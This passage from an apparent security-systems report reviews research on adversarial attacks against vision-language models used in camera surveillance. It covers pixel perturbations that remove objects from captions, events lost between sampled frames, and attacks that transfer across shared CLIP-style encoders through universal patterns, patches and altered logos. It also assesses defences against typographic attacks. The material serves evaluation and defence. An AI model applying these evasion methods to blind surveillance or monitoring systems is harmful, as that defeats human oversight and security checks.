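An omission in a description can be hard to notice, for example when the text mentions the gate, the van and the weather but not the man with the ladder. Three studies tried to cause such omissions with digital attacks, which alter the pixels of an image file and so require access to the footage.

In the first experiment, from *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images* (2024), Daw, Chung and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory selected 50 photographs from COCO, each with two main objects. They changed the pixels so that CLIP's similarity score fell for the name of one object but not for the other. They then passed the images to CLIP-Cap, a captioning model that combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model GPT-2.

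In 47 of the 50 cases (94%), the caption left out the first object but still mentioned the second. When the researchers lowered the first score without protecting the second, the rate fell to 72%, mostly because the second object often disappeared too. A second version of the attack, which used whole captions instead of object names, succeeded in 90% of cases and produced captions closer in meaning to the ones the researchers wanted.

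The researchers acknowledge that their measure does not account for bad grammar or invented objects. The attacker also had access to the captioning model's image encoder, so the test shows that the effect carries over from the encoder to the written text, but not that the attack would work against an unknown encoder. The attack may also affect search, because it lowers the same kind of similarity score that a CLIP-based search uses for ranking. A single altered image could therefore be missing from search results and have its contents left out of the caption, although Daw and colleagues did not test this.

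*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) presents the same kind of attack as a privacy tool for people who share photographs. It changes the pixels so that, inside the image encoder, the tiles covering the private object pass as little information as possible to the rest.

The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models had correctly recognised the object. They then asked each model whether the object was in the attacked picture. LLaVA still recognised it in 1.7% of cases, BLIP-2 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%.

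These objects filled more than 60% of the picture on average, while a person in a wide camera view may fill less than 1%. Hiding such a large object also leaves little to describe. The captions before and after the attack had an average similarity of 0.51 for LLaVA and 0.30 for the other two models (identical captions would score 1). The scores don't separate changes due to the missing object from errors about the rest of the picture.

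### Why a crude removal leads to an invention

If an attacker covers the man at the gate with a grey block, the VLM still receives features for that part of the image, but they represent neither the man nor the gate behind him. The language model writes a likely description from these features and the rest of the scene. Because its training strongly associates loading bays with certain objects, it may report a forklift where the man stood.

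In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) blurred or masked the chickens in a picture of a fence, and the model then described dogs or cows. When VIP hid a person near a park bench, the caption added a fire hydrant and described the scene as an abstract painting.

Their own method makes the features of the hidden region resemble those of the background around it, so the model receives something like more fence or more pavement. In the park picture, the caption then left out the person but kept the bench and the pigeons. They tested it on the same three VLMs as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, with pictures from ImageNet and COCO. The COCO results for LLaVA are typical:

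| Method | Hidden object missing from caption | Objects in original caption still mentioned | Share of objects in new caption that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the object | 100% | 41% | 59% |
| VIP | 88% | 48% | 52% |
| Blending with the background | 95% | 82% | 18% |

*From Guesmi and Shafique.*

The last two columns add up to 100% in every row, and in 23 of the 24 attack results in the full comparison, although their definitions do not require this. One divides by the number of objects in the original caption and the other by the number in the new caption, and a new object counts as invented only if a separate detector cannot find it in the picture. The share of invented objects may therefore not be an independent measurement, which weakens the numerical support for the explanation, although the published examples still fit it.

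Even with the smoother method, the hidden object is sometimes misidentified in the caption rather than left out. In one underwater picture, it became a sea urchin, which was wrong but plausible on a coral reef. A security guard might question a caption that mentions fireworks in a loading bay, but a caption that describes an empty loading bay gives no reason to open the video. However, Guesmi and Shafique's attack is white-box, so it requires much more of the attacker than holding up a sign.

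### Events that fall between frames

Video models also leave out events when nobody has computed an attack. One cause is frame sampling. If software takes *n* evenly spaced frames from a video of length *T*, the chance that all of them miss an event of length *d* is

$$P(\text{missed})=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{d\,n}{T}\right)$$

When a model samples 16 frames from a two-minute video, they are 7.5 seconds apart, and a four-second event has a 47% chance of falling between them. With 32 frames from an hour of footage, the gap is almost two minutes, and a man who crosses the yard in ten seconds has a 91% chance of appearing in none of them. NVIDIA's live indexing takes a frame every 1.25 seconds and would capture him, so the risk of missing an event is greatest when a model summarizes a long recording in one pass.

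A second cause is compression. The language model can handle only a limited amount of input, so many video models merge neighbouring image features. Reducing a grid of 14 by 14 features to 7 by 7 leaves a quarter as many. In the earlier example of a camera that records 96 pixels per metre at 10 metres, a standing person fills about 0.4% of the frame. That is less than one cell of the original grid and about a fifth of a cell in the compressed one.

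In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025; not the *SceneTAP* group) measured how often models overlook events that people can plainly see. They inserted violent, criminal or pornographic footage into 200 ordinary videos in three ways: as a four-second clip replacing part of the video, as a small inset in every frame, and as a transparent layer over every frame. They then asked five open models whether the video contained such material.

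| Model | Four-second clip | Small inset | Transparent layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video, 7 billion parameters | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 7 billion | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 32 billion | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

*Share of edited videos in which the model answered no, averaged over the three kinds of material, from Cao and colleagues.*

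Skipped frames explain only part of these misses. Sampling 16 frames from a two-minute video would skip a four-second clip about half of the time, and sampling eight would skip it about three quarters of the time, but the models overlooked at least 93% of these clips. They also missed the transparent layer most of the time, even though it was present in every frame.

Cao and colleagues therefore propose, as a third cause, that the language model gives too little weight to the visual features. They tested this by comparing LLaVA-Video with its image encoder alone. A simple classifier on the encoder's output recognised the harmful videos much more often than the complete model did, so at least some of the information had reached the encoder and was lost later.

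The omission rates need some caution because a model that always answered no would score 100%. LLaVA-Video was able to answer yes, since its omission rate fell below 20% once the inset was half the frame's width and height. Cao and colleagues tested only this model with such large insets. For the other models, the rates may not distinguish a failure to notice violence or crime from a general reluctance to report it. An abrupt cut to a fight in another place also differs from a fight that breaks out in the car park the camera is already filming.

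A model could correctly answer yes without understanding the event. The researchers published nine cases in which a model recognised the material and was then asked when it appeared. It gave the wrong time in all nine, and in four of them the time was later than the end of the video. An investigator who relied on such an answer would look in the wrong part of the recording.

### Events that do not fit the story

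Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, studied omissions that sampling cannot easily explain. They inserted a clip from one video into another and asked models to describe the combined video. They made 9,000 of these combinations from 1,000 original videos. Each inserted clip was at least an eighth as long as the original video, so that the models' sampling would not skip it.

On average, the open models left out more than half of the original events. They also left out many of the inserted ones, and at least 70% of their captions contained an invented or misinterpreted event. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. Errors increased when the models received fewer frames.

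Lee and colleagues attribute these errors to a preference for coherent stories, which training encourages because it makes descriptions read smoothly. If they are right, security footage is difficult for these models because the event that matters usually breaks the routine. But some omissions have a simpler explanation. A short caption has to leave things out, so a model may have detected an event and left it out as unimportant. Asking the model directly about the event would distinguish between these explanations, and the benchmark includes such questions alongside the captions.

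General test scores are a poor guide to hallucination. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) found that the video system EVA had the best results on two standard tests of video understanding but did poorly on two tests of hallucination. A buyer should therefore ask for separate measurements of omissions and inventions. ARGUS, a benchmark described in the survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), measures both in free-form captions. According to the survey, ARGUS's developers believe that models invent more when they write freely than when they choose from a list of answers.

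### Many cameras and one searcher

Hiding completely from a video search is harder when a site has several cameras. A man who walks through the site may appear in dozens of clips, and every one of them must rank too low in the results for an investigator to notice. An investigator who finds just one clip learns the time and place and can then watch the footage from neighbouring cameras directly.

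The errors in these experiments pose the greatest risk to staff who treat search results or summaries as proof that an event never happened. For example, an investigator may want to confirm that nobody carried a ladder out that week. A ranked list without a minimum score always contains clips, so the first page looks much the same whether the event never happened or the right clip is in thousandth place. A summary that does not mention a ladder is equally weak evidence.

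Searching both captions and clip embeddings can help if the two methods miss different events. A caption search cannot find an event that the captions omit, but the clip's embedding may still match the query. The benefit is smaller if both methods depend on the same sampled frames, because neither can represent what happened between those frames.

None of these experiments used an archive from fixed cameras, where thousands of clips share the same background. They also did not measure how people search, such as how far they scroll, when they rephrase a query, or whether an odd caption makes them open the video. Tian and colleagues recruited 17 experts, but only to judge whether the changes to the videos were visible.

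An integrator could fill part of this gap with a site's own footage. Staff would act out a few known events and index the clips with the ordinary recordings. Colleagues who have not seen the clips would then search for them. The record should include each clip's rank in the full results for every query the colleagues type, and whether they found the clip.

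## Whether a shared backbone makes evasion carry over between vendors

A second vendor's software can catch what a company's first product misses only if the two products fail on different clips. If both vendors built on the same backbone, a pretrained model that different products can share, someone might evade both products with the same patch or sign.

### Counting joint failures

Assume that each product misses the man with probability *p*, and that *r* is the correlation between their failures. The probability that both miss him in the same clip is

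$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the rate that chance alone would produce. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the failures coincide. For *p* = 0.2:

| Correlation *r* | Both products fail | Second fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The second product catches only 40% of the clips the first one missed if the correlation is 0.5, and none of them if it is 1.

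Products can have correlated failures without sharing any software. Suppose half of all clips are dark, and each product independently misses 40% of the people in dark clips and nobody in bright ones. Each product then misses 20% of people overall, and both miss the same person in 8% of clips, a correlation of 0.25. A test has to compare products that share an encoder with products that do not to show that sharing one increases the correlation.

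Most transfer studies report a failure rate for each model, not which images each model got wrong. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint rate can lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both fail})\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;p_2)$$

For example, if an attack works on 60% of images against one model and 50% against another, both models fail on between 10% and 50% of the images. The published averages therefore show how often an attack succeeds, but usually not how strongly the two models' failures are correlated, which a buyer of two products needs to know.

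### Arguments for and against carry-over

Research on algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, covers the problem more generally. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. They showed that the firms can make worse hires overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. The result does not apply directly to security cameras, which do not compete for applicants, but it shows that a product can be the best choice for each buyer and still be a bad choice for buyers as a group.

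*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the question here. It divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 gives a ratio of 3 (12% divided by 4%). The study found that sharing training data reliably increased joint failures, while sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. However, it measured ordinary errors, whereas an attacker can look for inputs that make the models fail together.

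The argument for carry-over is simplest when two vendors use the same public encoder without changing its weights. If both products feed it the same picture, they get the same embedding, so a patch that makes the embedding misleading affects both. An attacker can compute such a patch without either product by using the public encoder as a surrogate.

In a VLM, the misleading features still have to pass through the connector to the language model. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, worked out when they must do so. If an attack changes the image features *Z* by Δ*Z*, LLaVA's matrix *W* passes on a change in the language model's input *H* of at least

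$$\lVert\Delta H\rVert\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert\Delta Z\rVert$$

Here σ_min(*W*), the smallest singular value of the matrix, is the smallest factor by which *W* can scale a change. If it is 0.3 and the features change by 10 units, the language model's input changes by at least 3 units. But if *W* maps the feature vectors to fewer dimensions, this value is zero, and some changes disappear. Even when the value is positive, the inequality guarantees only that the language model's input changes, not that its answer becomes wrong.

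Encoders with different weights may also share weaknesses if they learned from similar web data, as Qraitem and colleagues' results with logos and misspellings suggest.

However, vendors do not have to use a public encoder unchanged. They may fine-tune its weights or attach different detection heads and language models. They may also crop and resize frames differently, which blurs a pattern computed for another resolution. The products may also sample different frames from different cameras.

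Grounding DINO missed far fewer people with patches when Liang and colleagues lowered its confidence threshold. If two vendors sold products that used this detector and differed only in that threshold, the product with the lower one could still detect most of the people the other missed.

### One pattern for many encoders

Huang and colleagues ran the largest test of carry-over between encoders. They computed a single faint pattern that shifts the embedding of any image. They made versions of it using pools of 16, 32 and 64 public CLIP-style encoders, then tested these versions on nine encoders outside the pools, five from OpenAI and four from other developers.

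They define the attack success rate as the share of the original performance that the encoder loses:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{attacked}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the success rate is 75%. This differs from the share of images on which the attack works, so these figures can't be compared with the patch results for detectors.

| Encoders used to make the pattern | Classification, average of eight datasets | Classification, ImageNet only | Finding an image from a text query |
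|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 58.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 65.8% |

*Share of the original performance lost, averaged over nine encoders that the researchers had not used to make the pattern, from Huang and colleagues.*

The best earlier method reached 51.6% on the eight datasets. Most of the improvement came from using 16 encoders instead of one, and the last doubling of the pool added only 2 points. An attacker therefore needs only a reasonably varied selection of the public encoders.

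The average over eight datasets overstates the effect on ordinary photographs because it includes two collections of very small pictures, on which the encoders lost 88% and 98% of their accuracy. On four collections of larger photographs, they lost 57% to 65%. Every image in the search test carried the pattern, whereas only the attacker's own clips would carry it in a camera archive, so the test did not measure how far those clips would fall in the ranking.

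Of the nine encoders, the four not made by OpenAI each had a close relative in the pool of 64, trained with the same method on the same data. The five OpenAI encoders had none, because the pool contained no OpenAI encoders and OpenAI has not released its training data. The pattern still beat the earlier methods on all nine, so its effect did not depend on having a relative in the pool.

The pattern depended more on what the encoders had learned than on the photographs used to compute it. Using COCO photographs instead of ImageNet ones lowered the average success rate only from 69.2% to 65.4%. Most of the patterns resembled buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, but when Huang and colleagues used encoders fine-tuned on satellite images, the pattern looked like a satellite image. These resemblances suggest that the attack uses features that encoders learn from similar data, though a few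 pictures aren't enough to confirm this.

Transfer also depends on the direction. Patterns made on vision transformer encoders, which cut the image into tiles, worked on older convolutional encoders, but patterns made on convolutional encoders worked poorly on vision transformers. An attack made for product A may therefore fool product B much more often than the other way round. The correlation formula does not capture this difference because it gives the same result when the two products are swapped.

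A second version of the pattern moves an image towards a sentence of the attacker's choice. With the largest pool, the encoders matched the image to that sentence rather than to the ordinary labels in 80.4% of cases across the eight datasets. When the sentence was used to search 3,900 images, the altered image ranked 168th on average. A random ranking would put it near 1,950th on average, so the attack clearly works, but an operator checking the first ten results would usually not see the image.

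All of these patterns alter every pixel, so a person who only walks through a gate cannot use them.

### The patch version

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues tested a patch that covers part of the image. A patch is closer to something a person could carry, but they again inserted it digitally.

| Encoders used to make the patch | Classification, average of eight datasets | Classification, ImageNet only | Finding an image from a text query |
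|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49.9% | 48.1% | 49.0% |
| 32 | 55.9% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 64 | 96.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

*Share of the original performance lost on nine unseen encoders, from Huang and colleagues.*

The larger pool may not account for all of the rise from 55.9% to 96.0%, because the researchers did not fix the size of the patch. They only penalised large patches, and the penalty was weaker for the larger pools, so the last patch may have worked better partly because it covered more of the picture. They reported no results for a plain patch of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from misleading the encoder and how much from hiding the object.

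The patch also worked on encoders that developers had fine-tuned to resist faint patterns. Two such encoders lost 13.4% and 6.6% of their accuracy to the every-pixel pattern, but about 96% to the patch. Fine-tuning does not reliably stop an attack from carrying over, especially if it trained the model against a different kind of change. The same doubt about size applies here.

The patches also have not been tested in front of a camera. Older adversarial shirts had no measurable effect on newer detectors, so a printed pattern that fools one generation of models may not fool the next.

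### Models that do not contain the surrogate

An attack can also carry over to models that do not contain the encoder used to make it. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a single public CLIP model to compute a pattern meant to produce a chosen wrong answer, such as a particular object class. Their attacker knows which classes the target model can report, but has no access to the model's weights or training data and sends it no test images.

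The researchers designed the attack to also work on image classifiers unrelated to CLIP, and tested it on 85 models and four image collections. Its highest success rates were 85.1% on ImageNet and 99.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures.

Xu and colleagues also report best-case success rates of 84% against commercial image search services, including Google and Baidu, and 80% against the VLMs GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Both VLMs now have successors, but the results still show that keeping a product's encoder secret does not prevent transfer. In these tests too, the pattern changed the whole image.

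This result weakens the assumption that choosing a product with a different encoder protects a buyer. It also means that two products that fail under the same attack do not necessarily share a backbone.

### VLMs that contain the same encoder

Huang and colleagues also tried their every-pixel pattern on four VLMs. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 use the same OpenAI encoder, while BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 share one from another family, EVA-CLIP. Each pair therefore allows a comparison between VLMs that receive nearly the same misleading features.

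| VLM | Image encoder | Loss in captioning | Loss in answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI CLIP | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | OpenAI CLIP | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 64.1% | 53.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 28.6% | 17.6% |

*Share of the original score lost with the pattern made on 64 encoders, on COCO captions and OK-VQA questions, from Huang and colleagues.*

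In captioning, one VLM in each pair lost about twice as much as the other. The connector and language model made a large difference, so the encoder alone did not determine the damage. MiniGPT-4 also received larger images than BLIP-2, so the researchers had to stretch the pattern further, which may explain part of the gap between those two models. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA received images of the same size.

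The wrong descriptions resembled each other even when the encoders differed. In one published example, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 all described a picture of a mountain river as a book cover after the attack. These are selected examples, but they matter to anyone who uses one VLM to check another, because an operator may take two matching wrong answers as confirmation.

Evasion carries over much more strongly when the attacker uses the target's exact encoder. Mei and colleagues computed a separate faint change for each image using only the VLM's encoder, OpenAI's CLIP. They then scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

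| Target VLM | Its image encoder | Score without attack | Attack made on OpenAI's CLIP | Attack made on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FARE, a fine-tuned copy of CLIP | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | TeCoA, another fine-tuned copy | 88.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2's encoder | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Its own encoder | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
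| Qwen-VL | A different, larger CLIP-style encoder | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

*Caption scores on COCO, from Mei and colleagues. Lower scores after the attack mean better transfer.*

LLaVA, which uses the attacked encoder unchanged, lost 97% of its score, and OpenFlamingo, which contains the same encoder, lost 95%. This is the clearest support for the shared-backbone argument, because the attack worked on two VLMs with different language models even though the researchers computed it without using either VLM.

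The attack made on the original encoder had almost no effect on FARE and TeCoA, the models in the next two rows. Both started as copies of that encoder, but their developers then trained them to resist small changes to the image. The 92.2 is higher than the score without an attack, probably because Mei and colleagues used 500 images for the attack and the full collection for the comparison. Differences of a few points in this table therefore mean little.

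A common origin did not make the attack carry over in this case. But ordinary fine-tuning, for example on camera footage, may change an encoder's weaknesses much less than fine-tuning for robustness does. The experiment did not include an encoder that had only ordinary fine-tuning.

The attack mostly failed against VLMs with other encoders. Although Mei and colleagues allowed stronger changes to the images in these tests, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL each lost only about 5%. MiniGPT-4 lost 43%. Qwen-VL's encoder is also CLIP-style, so two products can both be advertised as "CLIP-based" and still differ enough for this attack to have little effect on one of them.

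The last column shows why such failures are not reliable protection. Attacks made on FARE, the more robust encoder, lowered Qwen-VL's score by 27%, mPLUG-Owl2's by 33% and MiniGPT-4's by 91%. Mei and colleagues suggest that a robust encoder forces the attack to make larger changes to the features, which then affect other encoders too. A vendor who finds that attacks made on one surrogate don't transfer to its product therefore can't conclude that attacks made on other surrogates will also fail.

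Whether an attack carries over also depends on which of the encoder's outputs each product uses. CLIP produces one summary vector, which search software compares with text, and separate features for each tile of the image, which LLaVA passes to its language model. In another test, an attack aimed at the summary vector reduced LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, while one aimed at the tile features reduced it to 7.1. An attack designed for a search product could therefore damage the captions of another vendor's VLM that uses the same encoder, but less than an attack designed for captioning would.

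*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), a study from the defence and technology company Thales, extends the encoder attack to four more recent models. It attacks Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision, each through its own encoder. With the smallest change tested, at least 93% of the descriptions no longer matched the originals, according to a language model that compared them. Attempts to produce a particular false description succeeded in 2% of cases for Phi and up to 41% for Granite, with the other two models in between.

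These results show that access to the encoder is often enough to disrupt the whole VLM. They are not evidence of transfer, because Zini and colleagues never tested an attack made for one VLM on another, which they name as future work. They also report no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so such noise might have changed some of the descriptions too.

The study gives an example of a shared backbone. Qwen2.5-VL comes in sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the smallest and largest use the same image encoder, which accounts for only 0.9% of the largest model's parameters. Two vendors could license models that differ greatly in size and price and still get the same features from each frame. It is unclear whether the larger language model would make better use of those features, as LLaVA's did with misleading words.

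### A logo tested on six VLMs

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, tested encoder sharing with something that looks like an ordinary object. They kept the outline of a familiar logo and changed its colours and position in the image until CLIP reported a category they had chosen. They did this separately for each pair of visible and infrared images, using the model's scores but not its weights. In a collection of pictures of people, CLIP reported the chosen category for 91% of the visible images.

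They then showed the same altered pictures to six VLMs. Four contain the attacked OpenAI encoder and two contain an EVA-CLIP encoder. A language model graded the VLMs' captions from 0 to 100 and marked their answers to questions as right or wrong.

The researchers also tested a random patch to control for the effect of covering part of the picture. The table gives the loss from the logo minus the loss from the random patch.

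| VLM | Captions, visible | Captions, infrared | Answers, visible | Answers, infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With the attacked encoder** | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| OpenFlamingo | 7.2 | 11.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-L | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| *Average* | *5.9* | *11.2* | *2.2* | *3.8* |
| **With another encoder** | | | | |
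| BLIP-2 with Flan-T5-XL | 1.1 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.9 | 11.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| *Average* | *2.0* | *9.4* | *3.6* | *3.7* |

*Additional loss in points, calculated from results by Zhang, Han and colleagues.*

For captions of visible images, the VLMs with the attacked encoder lost about three times as much on average as those with the other encoder. But their losses ranged from 0.4 points, the smallest of all six VLMs, to 12.1 points. For infrared captions, the averages were much closer. For answers about visible images, the VLMs with the other encoder lost more, and for answers about infrared images, the two groups lost practically the same amount.

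Sharing an encoder may therefore help the attack, but in this experiment it poorly predicts how much the attack will harm a particular VLM's performance. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and they also differ in their connectors, language models and training. The random patch is also an imperfect control, because the researchers optimised the logo's position, so the logo could have hidden more important parts of the picture than the patch did.

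The researchers also checked whether the VLMs' captions described the false category as a real thing in the scene rather than as a printed design. Averaged over the six VLMs, this happened in 30% of captions for visible images and 41% for infrared ones. An average score can hide this problem, which for security staff is different from a slightly worse caption because the caption reports an object that isn't there.

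Zhang, Han and colleagues obtained similar success rates on three other CLIP-style encoders, but they optimised new logos for each. The results therefore show that several encoders have the weakness, but not that one logo would fool them all. The researchers tested the logos only as digital overlays and left physical-world tests to future work.

### Weaker transfer to other tasks

Two vendors may share a model but use it for different tasks, such as search and grounding. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) tests how well an attack made for one task works on another. The full method adds the same faint pattern to every image and replaces a word in the text. A person in front of a camera cannot change the operator's query, so the results for the image pattern alone are more relevant here.

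They made this pattern with a CLIP encoder of the type ViT-B/16 and used it to disrupt searches for images by text:

| Target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (the surrogate itself) | 89.3% |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 76.4% |
| CLIP ResNet101 | 74.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 45.7% |
| TCL | 24.4% |
| ALBEF | 21.2% |

*Image pattern only, from Zhang, Bai and Huang.*

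The attack carried over well within the CLIP family but weakly to TCL and ALBEF, which were trained differently. Both use the same type of image encoder as the surrogate, so sharing that design was not enough for the attack to carry over well. They also take larger images, so the researchers had to enlarge the pattern, which may explain some of the drop.

Changing the task weakened the effect even when the model family stayed the same. Patterns made on ALBEF with four earlier attack methods that alter only the image succeeded in 63% to 87% of cases against ALBEF's search results. Against a version of ALBEF built for grounding, they lowered accuracy from 51.2% only to between 45.5% and 48.2%. Patterns made on CLIP lowered the same model's accuracy to between 48.5% and 50.5%.

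A pattern that disrupts search may therefore leave grounding almost intact, even in a closely related model. However, the grounding test also used a different set of photographs, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference. The full method lowered grounding accuracy to about 32%, but it also replaced a word in the query.

Captioning results are similar. Patterns made on CLIP lowered the caption score of BLIP, a captioning model, from 131.4 to between 106.6 and 127.1, a loss of 3% to 19%. Zhang, Bai and Huang suggest that search and captioning have different weaknesses because search depends on the overall similarity between an image and a text, while captioning needs finer detail.

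Mei and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacking the encoder alone caused a near-total loss of caption quality. The two findings are compatible because Mei and colleagues used the exact encoder inside the target VLM and computed a new pattern for each image, while Zhang, Bai and Huang used one pattern for all images and a different target model. If a vendor keeps a public encoder unchanged, using it for a different task offers little protection against an attacker who has the footage. The attack loses much more of its effect if the vendor has adapted the model or the attacker must use one pattern for all images.

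The evidence that evasion transfers is weaker for people in front of a camera than for digitally altered images. The strongest transfer results come from changing every pixel, and the patch and the logo were inserted digitally, with imperfect controls for size or position. Printed words may be the more realistic shared weakness because an attacker needs no surrogate model to use them. Products with unrelated encoders could also fail on the same sign if both encoders learned to read from captioned web images.

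### An experiment on real products

No published study appears to have compared commercial surveillance products with and without a common encoder. An independent laboratory could make this comparison if vendors agreed to the test and disclosed which encoders they use. It would need at least two products that use one encoder and two that use another, preferably all with the same functions.

The laboratory would make two printed objects of the same size, one to mislead encoder A and one to mislead encoder B. Volunteers would carry each of these, and a plain object of the same size, past a camera. Every product would then process the same recordings, so differences between cameras could not affect the result. A second round with each vendor's own camera and usual settings would show how much of the effect remains in normal use.

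Comparing the two misleading objects would isolate the role of the encoder. Let *f*(A, *a*) be the failure rate of the products with encoder A when the volunteer carries the object made for that encoder, and name the other three rates in the same way. The effect of sharing is then

$$D=\big[f(A,a)-f(A,b)\big]-\big[f(B,a)-f(B,b)\big]$$

In an invented example, the A products fail in 40% of clips with the object made for A and 20% of clips with the object made for B. The B products fail in 25% and 35%, respectively. The effect is (40 − 20) − (25 − 35), or 30 percentage points. If one object hid more of the body than the other, it would raise the failure rate of all the products by roughly the same amount, and the subtraction would cancel that increase.

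The laboratory should keep the result for every clip and every product, because average failure rates do not show how often two products fail on the same clip. If each product fails on 20% of clips, the laboratory would need roughly 180 independent clips for each pair of products to distinguish a joint failure rate of 4% from one of 12% with 80% power. Clips of the same volunteer filmed on the same afternoon would not be independent.

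It would also have to score detection, search and written descriptions separately, since the ALBEF results suggest that an attack can succeed on one task and hardly affect another. Including a product with an encoder fine-tuned on ordinary camera footage would add a case that Mei and colleagues did not cover, because both of their fine-tuned copies had been trained to resist attacks.

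## Tests of defences

Most published defences against misleading text and patches work well against attackers who do not know about them. Few of the experiments below test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get around it.

A defence also causes some errors, and almost all security footage contains no attack. A camera records 8,640 ten-second clips a day. If a defence causes errors in 1% of ordinary clips, it affects about 86 a day, probably far more than the number of attacks it prevents.

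Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that defences for image classifiers often work only against particular kinds of attack, and that none works against every kind. A buyer therefore has to ask separately how a system is defended against attacks that use words and attacks that use patches.

### Weakening the encoder's reading of words

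Some defences against typographic attacks switch off the attention heads that copy information about written words into CLIP's summary vector. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, find these heads as follows:

1. They add text to ordinary photographs and measure how much of each head's attention falls on the text.
2. They switch off the heads one at a time, starting with the one that attends most to text.
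3. A head stays off only if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words.
4. They stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

The method switches off at most about 10% of the attention heads and needs no retraining. It raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on ImageNet pictures with added words, and by up to 31 points on other datasets. Accuracy on ordinary pictures nearly always stayed within one point of the original. The largest loss was 1.7 points, in recognising aircraft models.

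*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, from July 2026, looks for the same kind of heads with a different method, probing each head with random directions and measuring how much of the response comes from the part of the picture that contains text. The study compared this method with Dyslexify and with Defense-Prefix, an older method that leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra word to put before each label.

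| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Signs and billboards | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Concept localisation | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

*Accuracy averaged over five CLIP-style encoders. The first four collections contain misleading words. The first row is calculated from the results for each encoder.*

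The newest method did best, but its lead is uncertain because two of the collections have only 110 and 171 photographs, and Dyslexify had far fewer pictures than it normally uses to choose its attention heads. With its usual number of pictures, Dyslexify averaged 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the first three collections. The fourth collection is the most relevant to street cameras because its words appear on street signs, billboards and similar surfaces, though an image generator added them.

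After concept localisation, the encoders still chose the written word in 7% to 31% of the pictures, depending on the encoder and collection. The study did not test whether an attacker who knew of the defence could find words that still worked. The method also targets heads that respond to text, so it may do little against the text-free logos that misled the encoders in Qraitem and colleagues' experiments.

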